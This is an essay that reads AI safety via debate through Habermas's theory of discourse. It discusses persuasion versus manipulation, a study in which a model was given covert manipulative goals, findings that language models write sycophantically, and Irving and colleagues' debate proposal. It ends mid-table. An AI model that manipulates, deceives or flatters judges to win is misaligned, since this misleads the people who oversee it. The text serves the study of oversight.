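# Persuasiveness, validity and the force of the better argument in AI debate

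## What does it mean for the better argument alone to decide?

In research on the safety of artificial intelligence, debate is a protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. Researchers study it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. The judge does not need to be able to work out the answer alone, only to tell which side has the better case. The German philosopher and social theorist Jürgen Habermas, whose key concept was communication according to Fuchs (2026) in *Reason and Communication*, had a similar hope. He held that people who argue in earnest have to suppose that nothing will move them except the better argument. Both ideas require better arguments to be more persuasive, but an audience can easily find the worse argument more convincing.

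Suppose a woman with no symptoms tests positive for a disease that one person in a thousand has. The test detects every case, but it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy people. Among a thousand people screened, the one who is ill and about fifty who are healthy will test positive, so her chance of having the disease is roughly 2 per cent. Her physician, who is warm and confident and has thirty years of experience, tells her it is 95 per cent, because the test errs on only one healthy person in twenty. A junior statistician in the room correctly disagrees, but speaks haltingly and loses her after the second sentence, and she believes the physician.

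People ordinarily talk about "winning an argument" without distinguishing truth, logical validity, support and persuasiveness, which differ in this case. Truth is a property of the conclusion alone, so "about 2 per cent" would still be true if the patient had got it from a horoscope. An argument is logically valid if its form guarantees that the conclusion follows from the premises, whether or not the premises are true. The physician's argument can be put in a valid form: anyone who tests positive on a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of the healthy has a 95 per cent chance of being ill; the patient has tested positive on such a test; therefore she has a 95 per cent chance of being ill. Its first premise, however, is false. Support is how far the reasons, together with everything else that bears on the question, give grounds for the conclusion. The statistician's head count strongly supports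 the claim that the patient is healthy, but one patient in fifty-one is ill, and for her that well-supported conclusion is false. Persuasiveness is how much an argument changes what its hearers believe or choose, whatever its merit, and the physician's argument is much more persuasive than the statistician's.

### Claims that a hearer can refuse

Habermas set out his account of speech in the two volumes of *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, its central idea is that speakers who assert, warn or promise take on an obligation, because they implicitly guarantee that they could give good reasons for what they have said. The hearer is free to answer yes or no. Habermas calls the claims that speakers undertake to defend in this way validity claims, and he holds that speakers make three with every speech act: that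 the statement is true, that the utterance is right by the norms that hold between the people concerned, and that the speaker is sincere.

Someone who shouts "The ice is thin" across a pond is both reporting and warning, and a skater can reject any of three claims she makes in doing so. He can dispute the truth of what she says by replying that the ice is a foot thick, her right to say it by replying that a stranger has no business telling him where to skate, or her sincerity by replying that she only wants the pond to herself. It is doubtful that there are exactly three such claims. The philosopher Andreas Dorschel objected that a hearer might also reject an utterance because of its volume or style, and Joseph Heath has argued that the claim to truth may be the only one built into the meaning of what people say. Fuchs counts a fourth, that the utterance is understandable. The exact number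 matters little for AI debate, because most of the questions researchers give the debaters have a true answer, and truth is the claim in dispute.

In Habermas's sense, a claim is valid if it deserves the hearer's acceptance because it is true, or justified in whatever way suits a claim of its kind. The word "validity" can mislead English readers here. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that the German *Geltungsanspruch*, "validity claim", does not have the logician's narrow sense. The physician's argument lacks validity in Habermas's broader sense, even if it is logically valid.

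The same theory classifies social action by what counts as success. In communicative action, people coordinate what they do by reaching an agreement that each of them can accept or reject for reasons. Epoché Magazine (2023) quotes Habermas's definition, on which participants measure any agreement by whether they mutually recognise the validity claims behind it. In strategic action, a person uses speech or other conduct to produce an effect on others. A speaker plays on a hearer's fears and desires to get what the speaker needs, and the hearer complies for what he gets in return, without finding the speaker's project worthy in itself. The physician acts communicatively, since he believes what he tells the patient and would defend it if she asked. A salesman for an expensive treatment could use the same words strategically, and his success would depend on her mistaking him for someone like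 the physician.

Habermas made the stronger claim that strategic uses of language are parasitic on communicative ones. This has some plausibility, since a swindler's reasons move people only because people are in the habit of treating reasons as reasons. But most commentators think Habermas did not show this by argument, partly because he built the conclusion into his definitions. Uwe Steinhoff holds that communicative uses depend on strategic ones instead, while Heath has offered a separate argument for Habermas's view. Fuchs objects to the whole division. If someone sends an anonymous death threat and the target replies that the police have it, each has conveyed a meaning to the other, and Fuchs sees no reason to deny that this is communication. The distinction survives these objections if it is read only as a difference between two aims a speaker may have. That reading is enough here,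 because asking whether better arguments win does not require a theory of all language.

### What arguers have to presuppose

When a hearer rejects a claim and asks for reasons, the conversation becomes what Habermas calls discourse, in which people argue over a disputed validity claim and aim for an agreement based on reasons. His view of what makes an argument good explains why he attached so many conditions to discourse. Following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, he took most arguments to be ampliative, which means that the conclusion goes beyond the premises and is at best probable or plausible. The strength of such an argument depends on how well it takes account of the relevant information and possible objections, which no one can judge from the argument alone. A set of reasons is strong only if it has withstood criticism, and withstanding criticism is informative only if the criticism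 was severe. That requires that the people who had objections could raise them and meant what they said. Habermas matches these three levels to logic, dialectic and rhetoric, which traditionally study arguments as products, the procedures for testing them, and the process by which they reach an audience.

His conditions belong mainly to the last level. In "Discourse Ethics: Notes on a Program of Philosophical Justification" (1983) he gave a sample of rules, borrowed from the legal theorist Robert Alexy. Everyone with the competence to speak and act may take part. Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs. No coercion, from inside the discussion or outside it, may keep anyone from using these rights. In later work he singled out four presuppositions as the most important:

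- nobody who could make a relevant contribution has been left out;
- the participants have an equal voice;
- they are free to speak their honest opinion, without deceiving others or themselves;
- the process contains no source of coercion.

The point of the conditions is to insulate the discussion from every influence except what Habermas called the "unforced force of the better argument".

He first described them in the essay "Wahrheitstheorien" ("Theories of Truth", 1973) as the conditions of an "ideal speech situation", and came close to defining truth as whatever everybody would agree on in such a situation. He soon saw difficulties with that view and never allowed the essay to appear in English. He now ties the truth of factual claims to the world, and only moral rightness to an idealised agreement. He also grew unhappy with the phrase, because it suggests a state that real discussions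 ought to reach or approximate. He came to think of the conditions instead as something that arguers cannot help presupposing, even though actual discussions rarely achieve full inclusion, equality and freedom from coercion, and nobody can ever certify that one has. His first book had already taken a similar approach to the coffee houses and salons of early modern Europe. In principle, readers there set rank aside and judged arguments by common standards, but almost all of them were educated men of property.

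People can still use a standard that nobody can meet or verify to rule outcomes out. Suppose that a committee reaches a unanimous finding and then learns that one member had received threats. The members can no longer regard the finding as reasonable, and they can see this without knowing what a perfect committee would look like. On Habermas's account, people may treat an outcome as reasonable only so long as scrutiny turns up no obvious exclusion, suppressed argument, manipulation or self-deception. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes his description of the presuppositions as "standards for a self-correcting learning process".

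According to the older entry, a neutral observer can check whether the parties have kept to an institution's rules, but only engaged participants can judge whether a claim has been severely tested. In AI debate, the designers of a protocol can fix the order of turns, the length of speeches and the access to evidence, and a program can verify compliance, but none of this shows whether anyone raised the strongest objection.

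Habermas condensed his view of norms, as opposed to facts, into two principles. Under the discourse principle (D), a rule of action is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. Under the universalisation principle (U), which applies specifically to moral norms, a norm is valid only if all concerned could freely accept the foreseeable consequences and side effects that everyone's following it would have for each person's interests and values. For example, the norm that grown children must look after ageing parents at home satisfies (D) only if parents, sons and daughters could all agree to it after an argument free of pressure. (U) specifies what they have to examine, including the effect of general observance on a daughter who gives up her job.

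The standing of the principles is contested. In 1983 Habermas meant to derive (U) from the rules of discourse together with a weak idea of what it is to justify a norm, and then to infer (D) from (U). He later reversed the order, and the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the step between the two as still unclear. He insisted that (U) requires real discussion with the people affected, which no one can replace by imagining their replies. What would count as the better argument on a moral question is a separate problem. But (D) shows that the mere fact of agreement carries no weight, and this applies to factual questions too. If one party obtained agreement to a rule by pressure or trickery, the rule is exactly as valid or invalid as it was before.

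### A force that a hearer is free to resist

The phrase "unforced force" makes sense, despite the apparent contradiction, because the hearer is free to say no. Unlike a threat, a reason works as a reason only if people judge it to be good, and they may withhold that judgment. Habermas (1998) wrote of the "weak force of epistemic reasons" when discussing morality, where people can see what they ought to do and still not do it. Good reasons affect the will, as a bad conscience shows, but they do not supply the motive to act.

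Being free to refuse a bad reason is different from being able to recognise one. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) quotes Habermas insisting that for reasons to be sound and "to be merely considered sound are not the same thing". But his conditions protect the freedom much more than the ability. In the consulting room example, the worse argument won even though, as far as any of the three people could tell, all four presuppositions held: nobody with anything relevant to contribute was missing, the statistician had a turn to speak, the physician was sincere, and no one threatened anyone.

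Habermas can reply that ten minutes in a consulting room is too short. In his view, claiming that something is true presupposes that a discussion would end in agreement if it were inclusive, reasonable and long enough. With another hour and a pencil, the patient could do the count herself. That is fair, but it makes the outcome depend less on the rules of discussion and more on the listener's competence and patience. None of the four presuppositions limits how far one participant's skill may exceed another's. This omission may be tolerable among people, since their skills differ only moderately and listeners can take advice and return to the question later. When AI systems are on one side and a human is on the other, the gap in skill is the first thing one would want to know about.

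Monti raises a different objection, that chatbots built on large language models do not make validity claims in the way people do. They have no experience of the world against which to verify a claim to truth, no standing as peers in a shared social life that could ground a claim to rightness, and, he holds, no inner states for a claim to sincerity to be about. They give a "communicative performance" without the full competence that Habermas had in mind. Even if he is right, the head count in the screening case would be just as good coming from a chatbot, because anyone can check it without trusting the speaker's sincerity. But a chatbot could not give the assurance that people rely on when they cannot check. A patient who cannot follow the arithmetic can still rely on the statistician's readiness to answer for it. The objection is therefore most serious when the hearer understands least,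 as when people supervise very capable systems.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Researchers who measure how AI systems influence people draw a distinction similar to Habermas's. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, and distinguishes kinds of it, including rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and respects the other person's autonomy. It offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if the evidence withstands the hearer's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately circumvents or degrades the hearer's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting information. Deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs,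 is a form of manipulation. On this account, the process of manipulation harms people even when it fails or has a harmless outcome, because it subverts their deliberation.

Habermas's premise depends on the distinction between persuading a hearer through her own judgment and bypassing it. If she changes her mind because the evidence survived her scrutiny, that is some indication that the evidence is good. But a technique that bypasses her judgment could also have persuaded her of the opposite view, so her change of mind then indicates only that the technique works. An onlooker who sees only that she now believes the claim cannot tell which has happened.

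Experimenters, like onlookers, can often see that a belief has changed without knowing what changed it. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, then either talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or turned over information cards, and afterwards stated their view again. In one condition, the model was told to pursue a covert goal using specific manipulative cues. In another, it had a covert goal but was not told to manipulate, and was told not to invent misinformation or deceive. The researchers called their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy", because a participant's change could reflect both persuasive and manipulative cues. They also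 found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far the model succeeded. The size of an effect on belief is therefore a poor guide to how it came about.

Manipulation and rational persuasion do not cover every case either. The physician's argument is not manipulation, because he does not deliberately circumvent anything, but it is not quite rational persuasion as Akbulut and colleagues define it, because his reasons are unsound. A rule against manipulation would not prevent honest errors like his from convincing people. One-sided selection of accurate facts is also hard to classify. Every participant in the Google DeepMind studies, including those who only turned over cards, saw material that favoured one option. In an AI debate, each side also selects material that favours its position, but it does so openly, and its opponent is there to supply what it leaves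 out.

### Tracking validity

The outcome of any such contest tracks validity if the better-supported side wins because it is better supported, and would have lost otherwise. The screening test shows why the last condition matters most. Suppose that the disease affects half the population instead of being rare. Of a thousand people, 500 are ill and test positive, and 25 of the 500 healthy people also test positive, so a positive result now means a 500 in 525 chance of illness, or about 95 per cent. The physician's figure is now correct. The patient, who trusts his manner and does not know how common the disease is, believes him as before. Her answer is right, but her verdict does not track validity, because she gave the same verdict when the disease was rare and he was badly wrong.

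In research on AI debate, the judge is a person or a weaker AI model who knows less than the debaters and has to decide between them. In a typical experiment, researchers choose questions whose correct answers (the ground truth) they already have, keep those answers from the judge, and score the verdicts against them. They often compare the results with those of consultancy, a protocol in which a single AI system argues to the judge for one answer, which may be right or wrong. No opponent is there to expose a weak step, so the judge has to find it unaided. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, the natural explanation is that the opposition helped them, and there are theoretical arguments for expecting it to help the true side in particular.

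Scores of this kind measure whether the verdict was correct, but usually not whether the better reasons produced it. Suppose a judge ignores the content and always sides with the more fluent debater. If that debater argues for the correct answer on 80 questions out of 100, the judge will be right 80 per cent of the time. If the debaters swap sides on the same questions, the figure drops to 20 per cent. Experimenters can guard against this shortcut by having each debater argue each side equally often, which brings the judge's accuracy down to chance, or 50 per cent. But if the judge already knows the answer, or if true answers sound more familiar than false ones, accuracy stays high whatever the debaters do, even when they swap sides.

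The score can also be wrong in the other direction. Suppose the question is whether the woman with the positive test has the rare disease. The judge follows the head count and sides with the debater who argues that she does not. In one of every fifty-one such cases she does have it, and the experimenters will mark the judge wrong even though the judge weighed the reasons correctly.

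## Can a contest between advocates who argue to win count as rational discourse?

Suppose a city must decide whether a bridge with a cracked pier is safe to reopen. Two copies of one AI model read the inspection files. City staff assign one copy the answer "safe" and the other the answer "unsafe". The copies take turns arguing for a few rounds before an official with no engineering training, who must then choose an answer. Neither copy can convince the other or tries to. Each earns a reward if the official sides with it.

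Habermas's four presuppositions are inclusion, an equal voice, honesty and freedom from coercion. The contest over the bridge violates some of these much more seriously than others.

### Which presuppositions survive

Debate is designed in a way that breaks the honesty rule Habermas took over from Robert Alexy, which allows speakers to assert only what they believe. The copy that calls the bridge safe would have called it unsafe if the staff had assigned the sides the other way round. A possible defence starts from Habermas's remark, in a note in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1984), that even a solitary thinker who starts to doubt a proposition has to take on the roles of proponent and opponent. An engineer working alone can argue for the bridge and then against it without deceiving anyone, and perhaps the two copies are only doing the same thing aloud. But the engineer judges her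 own exchange and knows everything that either side knows, while the official has to judge the copies without knowing everything they know.

Of Habermas's conditions for rational discourse, equality of voice is the one AI debate meets best. The designers can give both copies the same number of turns, the same word limit and the same files. Because the copies come from one model, they are also about equally skilled, which Habermas did not require. The equality holds only between the debaters, because the official mostly listens and could not argue as well as either of them if she spoke.

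Debate partly meets the condition of inclusion. No rule excludes arguments for "safe" or "unsafe", but neither debater argues for "safe for cars, not for lorries". An argument that helps neither side is likely to go unmentioned. Copies of one model also tend to miss the same things, so if one has overlooked a way in which piers fail, the other probably has too. Adding debaters, allowing more answers or using a different model on each side would reduce these omissions but not eliminate them.

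The official is free from coercion, since nobody threatens her and she can reject any reason she hears. But unless the designers let her abstain, she must choose one of the answers even if she rejects both arguments. It is less clear whether the copies are free from coercion. Nobody would call a discussion free if a human expert lost her job whenever she conceded a point. Whether a reward for winning can coerce a language model depends on whether the model has a will, which is a hard question. Either way, the reward makes concessions rare, so its effect on the discussion is much the same.

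Debate also lacks the aim that the four presuppositions serve, which is agreement among the participants. Debaters have fixed sides and are rewarded only for winning, so they end as opposed as they began, and the judge never sees one persuade the other. Seeing that would be useful evidence. If an engineer who had defended the bridge gave up her view after looking at her critic's calculation, the official would have a good reason to keep the bridge closed, even without understanding the calculation.

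### The case that debate is strategic action

A debater's success depends entirely on its effect on the judge, so its speech is strategic in Habermas's sense. If an unsound reason would sway the judge more than a sound one, the reward favours the unsound one. Someone who offers a reason in discourse also risks having her own mind changed by the reply, whereas a debater with an assigned side does not.

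According to the University of Groningen's *Habermas' consensus theory of truth*, discourse does not start from fixed premises, so it has no determinate outcome and looking for winning strategies makes no sense. An AI debate, by contrast, has a winner by the deadline, and researchers who study the protocol want to know which strategies win.

For Habermas, an agreement has authority because people who were free to refuse it accepted it for reasons. The official is free to refuse, so her verdict has a little of this authority. But she is one person, she did not choose which reasons to hear, and the two parties who know most about the bridge have not agreed to anything. On this view, a debate verdict might well be correct, but it could not count as the outcome of a rational discussion.

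This seems right as a description of what the debaters do, but it does not settle what kind of procedure they are taking part in. The staff set up the contest to find out whether the bridge will hold, not to win anything.

### The reply from the courtroom

Barristers, like AI debaters, argue for sides that someone else picked, yet few people conclude that trials are irrational. Habermas came close to that conclusion in a 1971 exchange with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, where he described the legal process as a form of strategic action. Alexy objected that it is a specific form of rational discussion, though it takes place under restrictions. According to *Habermas' Theory of Communicative Rationality* (Feteris, 1999), this criticism changed Habermas's mind, and he treats the legal process as communicative action in *The Theory of Communicative Action*.

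The new classification is more plausible than it sounds, because counsel can win only by offering something that would count as a reason for a correct judgment. She cannot ask the court to find for her client because he is rich or because she needs the fee. The University of Groningen's *Alexy's procedural approach to legal justification* describes Alexy's restrictions, which were inspired by Habermas's own conditions. They govern which forms of argument are allowed, how a decision must be justified and how the parties may move from one type of discussion to another, while established law helps them to find a shared basis. Feteris connects Habermas's change of view with the idea that legal procedures compensate for the shortcomings of ordinary practical discussion. People who argue about what to do run out of time, talk past each other and favour their own interests. A court addresses these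 problems with a timetable, rights of reply and a judge who has no stake in the result.

In the same book, Habermas called argumentation a "court of appeal" for everyday communication, to which people turn when routine no longer keeps disagreement in check and they do not want to settle it by force. He later rejected Alexy's stronger thesis that legal argument is a special case of general practical discourse. The reply on behalf of debate depends only on the weaker point that participants who argue to win can serve a procedure whose purpose is a justified verdict. I see no good objection to that point in anything Habermas wrote against Alexy.

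How far the courtroom comparison helps AI debate depends on what makes courtrooms work. A judge usually has to publish reasons, and a higher court can overturn them. The official deciding about the bridge may only have to name a winner, in which case nobody can tell whether she followed the argument about the pier or preferred one debater's tone. A lawyer also owes duties to the court as well as to her client, and may lose her licence if she knowingly misleads it. An AI debater has no comparable loyalty to the judge unless its designers manage to train it in.

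Even if the analogy between trials and AI debate were perfect, it would not show that debate tends to reach the right answer. Habermas changed his mind about what kind of action a trial is, which is a separate question from how often trials reach the right verdict. Lawyers have long argued over whether adversarial trials find the facts better than an investigating judge does, and one can accept everything Alexy said and still doubt that they do.

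### Monti's argument that language models are not communicative agents

The comparison so far has treated the debaters as if they were people with unusual instructions. Monti denies that they are participants in communication. Habermas left no systematic treatment of generative AI, so Monti bases the argument on Habermas's account of speech.

1. Using language well in a given situation (performance) is different from having the knowledge that lies behind such use (competence). The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for grammar. Habermas extended it to communicative competence, the know-how that lets people address each other and understand each other.
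2. Communicative competence requires the relations to the world, to other people and to one's own inner life that support the three validity claims.
3. Language models lack all three relations. They produce fitting sentences from statistical patterns, and whatever validity claims their text contains derive from the people who wrote the training data.
4. A communicative agent must also be able to account for itself to others and to change its conduct in the light of reasons. A chatbot can correct a mistake or alter its style when a user objects, but it cannot revise the rules that its developers imposed. If they ban a word, it can neither use the word nor contest the ban and change it.
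5. Language models therefore give communicative performances without being communicative agents. Monti calls them "linguistic machines".

The third premise is the most vulnerable to changes in technology. A model that runs a load calculation or opens the inspection file is checking a claim against something other than its training text. Monti could correctly answer that this is still not experience of a world the model lives in, but it is less clear why checking a number should require such experience. He asserts more than he argues that the models have no inner states, and philosophers disagree about this.

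The fourth premise treats criticizing a rule and changing it as the same ability. A chatbot can write a respectable critique of the ban on a word but cannot lift the ban, and many employees are in the same position. Monti's better point is that the critique does not change the chatbot's own conduct, whereas an employee who came to find a rule indefensible might break it or resign.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. If competence consists partly in having a life outside language, a model could produce flawless arguments forever without getting any closer to competence. Monti accepts something like this when he discusses explainability, the effort to make AI systems show why they gave an output. He thinks a chatbot that could show which training sources lay behind a statement would at least treat the user as someone owed an explanation, but the dialogue would still not be reciprocal.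 The conclusion is therefore about the speaker's standing and leaves open how good the speech is.

Monti writes that if a user ends a conversation convinced of something, the chatbot cannot have become convinced along with her, even if it prints a statement of conviction. He also reports findings that the values a model expresses vary with the language and the context, and he cites a proposal to regard a model as a superposition of cultural perspectives instead of an individual with views. The context, including a developer's instructions, determines which perspective comes out. Monti considers this a danger because companies and governments could steer what the public hears. AI debate deliberately uses this dependence on context when the staff assign each copy of the model its side.

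### Does it matter who gives the reason?

The natural reply to Monti, as with the head count in the screening case, is that a reason's quality doesn't depend on who gives it. The reply is strong, but it works better for some validity claims than for others, and unevenly even for claims to truth.

Suppose the copy arguing "unsafe" points out that the lorries on the bridge in the morning weigh 300 tonnes together, but the cracked pier is rated for 250. If the official accepts both figures, she can compare them herself. If the copy quotes a line from the inspection report, a program can confirm that the line is there. But suppose the other copy replies that cracks of this shape nearly always stop growing within a year. The official can't work this out herself or look it up in the file. She has to take somebody's word for it, so it matters a good deal whose word she takes.

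The reply works reasonably well for claims to rightness. The copies have no standing of their own to advise the city, but the city's rules can give their speeches a place in the proceedings. If a copy argues that residents ought to accept a small risk, the residents can weigh the argument without caring that the copy will never cross the bridge. They would have reason to resent a machine that told them what they ought to accept, but that objection concerns the machine's authority and doesn't weaken its argument.

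The reply does not redeem the claim to sincerity. Monti explains that people redeem this claim by acting consistently with what they profess. An engineer who says the bridge is safe can show that she means it by driving her children over it. The copy that says so can do nothing comparable, and it will argue the opposite as soon as the staff swap the sides. The protocol does not require the official to believe that the debaters are sincere. This does not matter for the lorries and the quotation, but it matters a lot for the claim about cracks, because the official cannot check that claim.

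Courts deal with this by keeping advocates apart from witnesses. Nobody treats counsel's closing speech as testimony. The expert who tells the court how cracks behave is a different person, who swears an oath, is cross-examined and can go to prison for lying. In the debate over the bridge, the copy that argues the case also supplies the expert knowledge, so it is both advocate and witness, but it swears no oath. I think this is the most serious weakness in the courtroom analogy. The only safeguard is that the other copy can object to false statements. That helps if the other copy notices the falsehood and the official can then tell which copy is right about cracks.

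### How models talk when asked to change a mind

*I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026; first published 2025) uses Habermas's theory to study how language models persuade. Its data come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award a mark called a delta to the comment that persuaded them. The posts all date from before 2016, so no language model wrote any of them. The researchers limited the data to social and political topics, which left 13,504 posts and 864,890 comments. They counted 7,254 of the comments as having changed the poster's view.

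They then gave the same posts to Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B-instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, with the added line "You have one chance to change my view", and collected one reply per post from each model. Automatic classifiers scored every text for nine "social dimensions", such as conveying knowledge, expressing trust, giving support, signalling similarity or showing conflict. The researchers compared groups of texts using the odds ratio, which is the odds of a feature in one group divided by its odds in the other. A feature found in a share *p* of a group has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). The odds of conveying knowledge were 1.84 times as high for successful human comments as for unsuccessful ones. If 20 per cent of the unsuccessful comments had conveyed knowledge, for example, about 32 per cent of the successful ones would have done so. The odds of signalling similarity were 1.58 times as high.

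The models wrote quite differently from the people who had changed minds. Nearly every model reply expressed trust, often in an opening such as "I understand your perspective", whereas trust was the second rarest dimension in the successful human comments. The odds of offering support were about six and a half times as high for model replies. The models had 47 per cent lower odds of conveying knowledge and 39 per cent lower odds of signalling similarity, the two dimensions associated with success among humans.

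People still preferred the model replies. The researchers showed crowdworkers 100 posts, each with one successful human comment and one reply from GPT-3.5-turbo, and asked which was more likely to change the poster's view. By majority vote of three workers per post, the model won 83 times. The workers also said which comments they agreed with. In the 58 cases where they agreed with both or neither, they chose the model 49 times, so their preference was not simply a matter of liking the conclusion.

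This is weaker evidence of persuasion than it looks because, as Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge, the workers were guessing what would persuade somebody else. Every human comment in the comparison had persuaded its reader, while none of the model replies had been tested that way. The study also doesn't establish that the friendly phrases won the votes, since the preference stayed about the same whether the human comment relied on trust or on knowledge. All three models date from 2023, so the figures are of little use for judging how persuasive current models are.

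Human comments were also more successful when they answered an appeal to knowledge, power or similarity with one of the same kind. GPT-3.5-turbo matched support, knowledge and similarity even more than the successful humans did. Dönmez and Falenska describe this as sycophantic, which usually means telling people what they want to hear, and conclude that the models engage in "nuanced communicative actions".

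Habermas could not have accepted that last description. For him, whether speech is communicative depends on what the speaker is trying to do, and the researchers had asked for replies that would change someone's view. They found that when the task is to have an effect on the reader, models produce more of the outward signs of speech aimed at understanding than people do. A model that says "I understand your perspective" also raises the kind of claim it has most trouble redeeming, if Monti is right about inner states. A judge should therefore not treat the phrase as evidence of whether the speaker is arguing in good faith. Debate may at least weaken the phrase's effect, because two copies of one model can be equally charming and the official still has to choose between them. The study does not test this, because the ChangeMyView replies faced no opponent.

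### Discourse or instrument

If debate has to be a form of discourse, it fails even if every verdict is correct, because the debaters are not sincere, nothing they hear can change their position, and they never agree. Better models would not help, because these are features of the protocol. Courts can work with insincere advocates, but they rely on witnesses, published reasons and appeals, which a bare debate protocol does not have.

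Debate makes more sense as a tool that shares one feature with discourse, which is that every claim is open to challenge by someone with the ability and motive to challenge it. That feature can be useful without the rest of Habermas's conditions, just as an engineer can learn from a reviewer who dislikes her and is competing with her for a contract.

The official would then rely on the debate as she relies on a strain gauge. She needs to know how the gauge performed on other bridges, where engineers later established the condition of the piers, but she doesn't need to think it sincere. AI debate has an advantage over the courts here. A court seldom finds out for certain whether its verdict was right, so it has to rely heavily on the fairness of its procedure. Researchers can score thousands of debates against ground truth, though they also have to check that the verdicts depend on the validity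 of the arguments, since a gauge stuck at the right value for one bridge is no use on the next. A gauge tested on small loads may also give wrong readings under large ones, which is a reason to test debate again whenever the debaters become more capable.

An instrument can only provide information about what it measures. Habermas criticised science and technology as an ideology that reduces practical questions about the good life to technical problems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. From a reliable debate, the city could learn that the pier has a 1 per cent chance of failing this winter. The residents would still have to argue out among themselves whether to reopen the bridge at that risk or make people drive an hour round by the valley.

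## Why should the true side win a debate between AI systems?

A city that relied on AI debate would want to know why it works as well as how well it has worked, just as engineers trust a strain gauge partly for its record and partly because they know that stretching a wire raises its electrical resistance. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the method, gave the original explanation. The researchers wanted to train AI systems on tasks that people can neither do nor check. Someone who could not make a robot do a backflip can still see whether it has done one, but a long technical answer may have a flaw too subtle for its reader to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its objection may be flawed too, and so on with no obvious end. In a debate, two systems continue this exchange until they reach something a person can judge.

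### The game and its central conjecture

The agents take turns making short statements to a human judge. The judge picks the winner by following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss.

Developers would train the agents by self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself and training reinforces whatever wins. The game-playing program AlphaZero became superhuman at Go through self-play. A novice who can't tell whether one of its moves is good can still let two copies play to the end and count the score. Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play in debate would approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. They also hoped that at every such equilibrium both agents would try to tell the truth as convincingly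 as possible.

City staff assigned the answers about the bridge. In the 2018 proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a false answer. Experimenters usually assign one agent the wrong answer to test whether a liar can win. If the honest side beats every liar, an agent trained to win should be honest when it has the choice.

All this depends on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings. The intuition is that a liar has to keep a whole false story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. They tried this out with a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat and the judge does not. The players can say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel. Alice truthfully says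 that the cat's green eye is at the centre of a certain small rectangle. Bob, who has to argue that the animal is a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob needs another lie to answer this, and eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. Irving and colleagues ran no formal test, but they found it extremely difficult to lie successfully against someone who knew how to play.

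In the paper's main example, two agents debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which puts Alaska ahead until Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped as soon as she felt sure might have chosen Bali without remembering the passport, or Alaska without knowing about the faster service. The debate therefore ends only when one agent resigns because it believes nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind.

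The full case for a vacation destination is a tree of points, replies and replies to replies. A debate follows a single path down that tree, so when Alice argues for Alaska over Bali by raising a passport problem, neither agent mentions Bali's beaches or the mild Alaskan summer. The path is evidence about the rest of the tree only if both agents play well. If Alice plays well, she uses her best objection, so when the passport objection fails, the judge can infer that the others would have failed too. For the same reason, Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii halfway through. Hawaii might be good advice, but by switching she concedes that Bali beats Alaska.

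The judge can also believe Bob about the two weeks without looking it up, because Alice could have won by showing he was wrong. This is the closest the proposal comes to solving the problem of advocates who serve as their own expert witnesses.

### What the complexity result proves

Irving and colleagues supported the conjecture with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a fast computer procedure, *H*, which reads the question and the statements and outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". *H* is fast in the sense that it runs in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square.

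Without help, *H* can answer only the questions in the class P, those that can be solved quickly. If a single agent proposes an answer and *H* only has to check it, the class widens to NP. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, for instance, but anyone who is told "83 times 97" can confirm it by multiplying. With two agents who take turns, the class widens to PSPACE, which contains every question that a computer could answer with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it took. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

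The proof is short, because a debate has the same structure as a standard way of writing such questions:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

Here *q* is the question, Alice chooses *x*₀ and *x*₂, and Bob chooses *x*₁. The formula means that Alice has a winning strategy. She has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until *H* accepts. Complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE question can be written in this form for a suitable *H*, so with optimal play Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes.

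The paper's example of counting prime numbers shows how a debate narrows to a claim *H* can check. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many are in each half. Her two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one of them is false, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong. She then divides that half, and they continue until they reach a single number.

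| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
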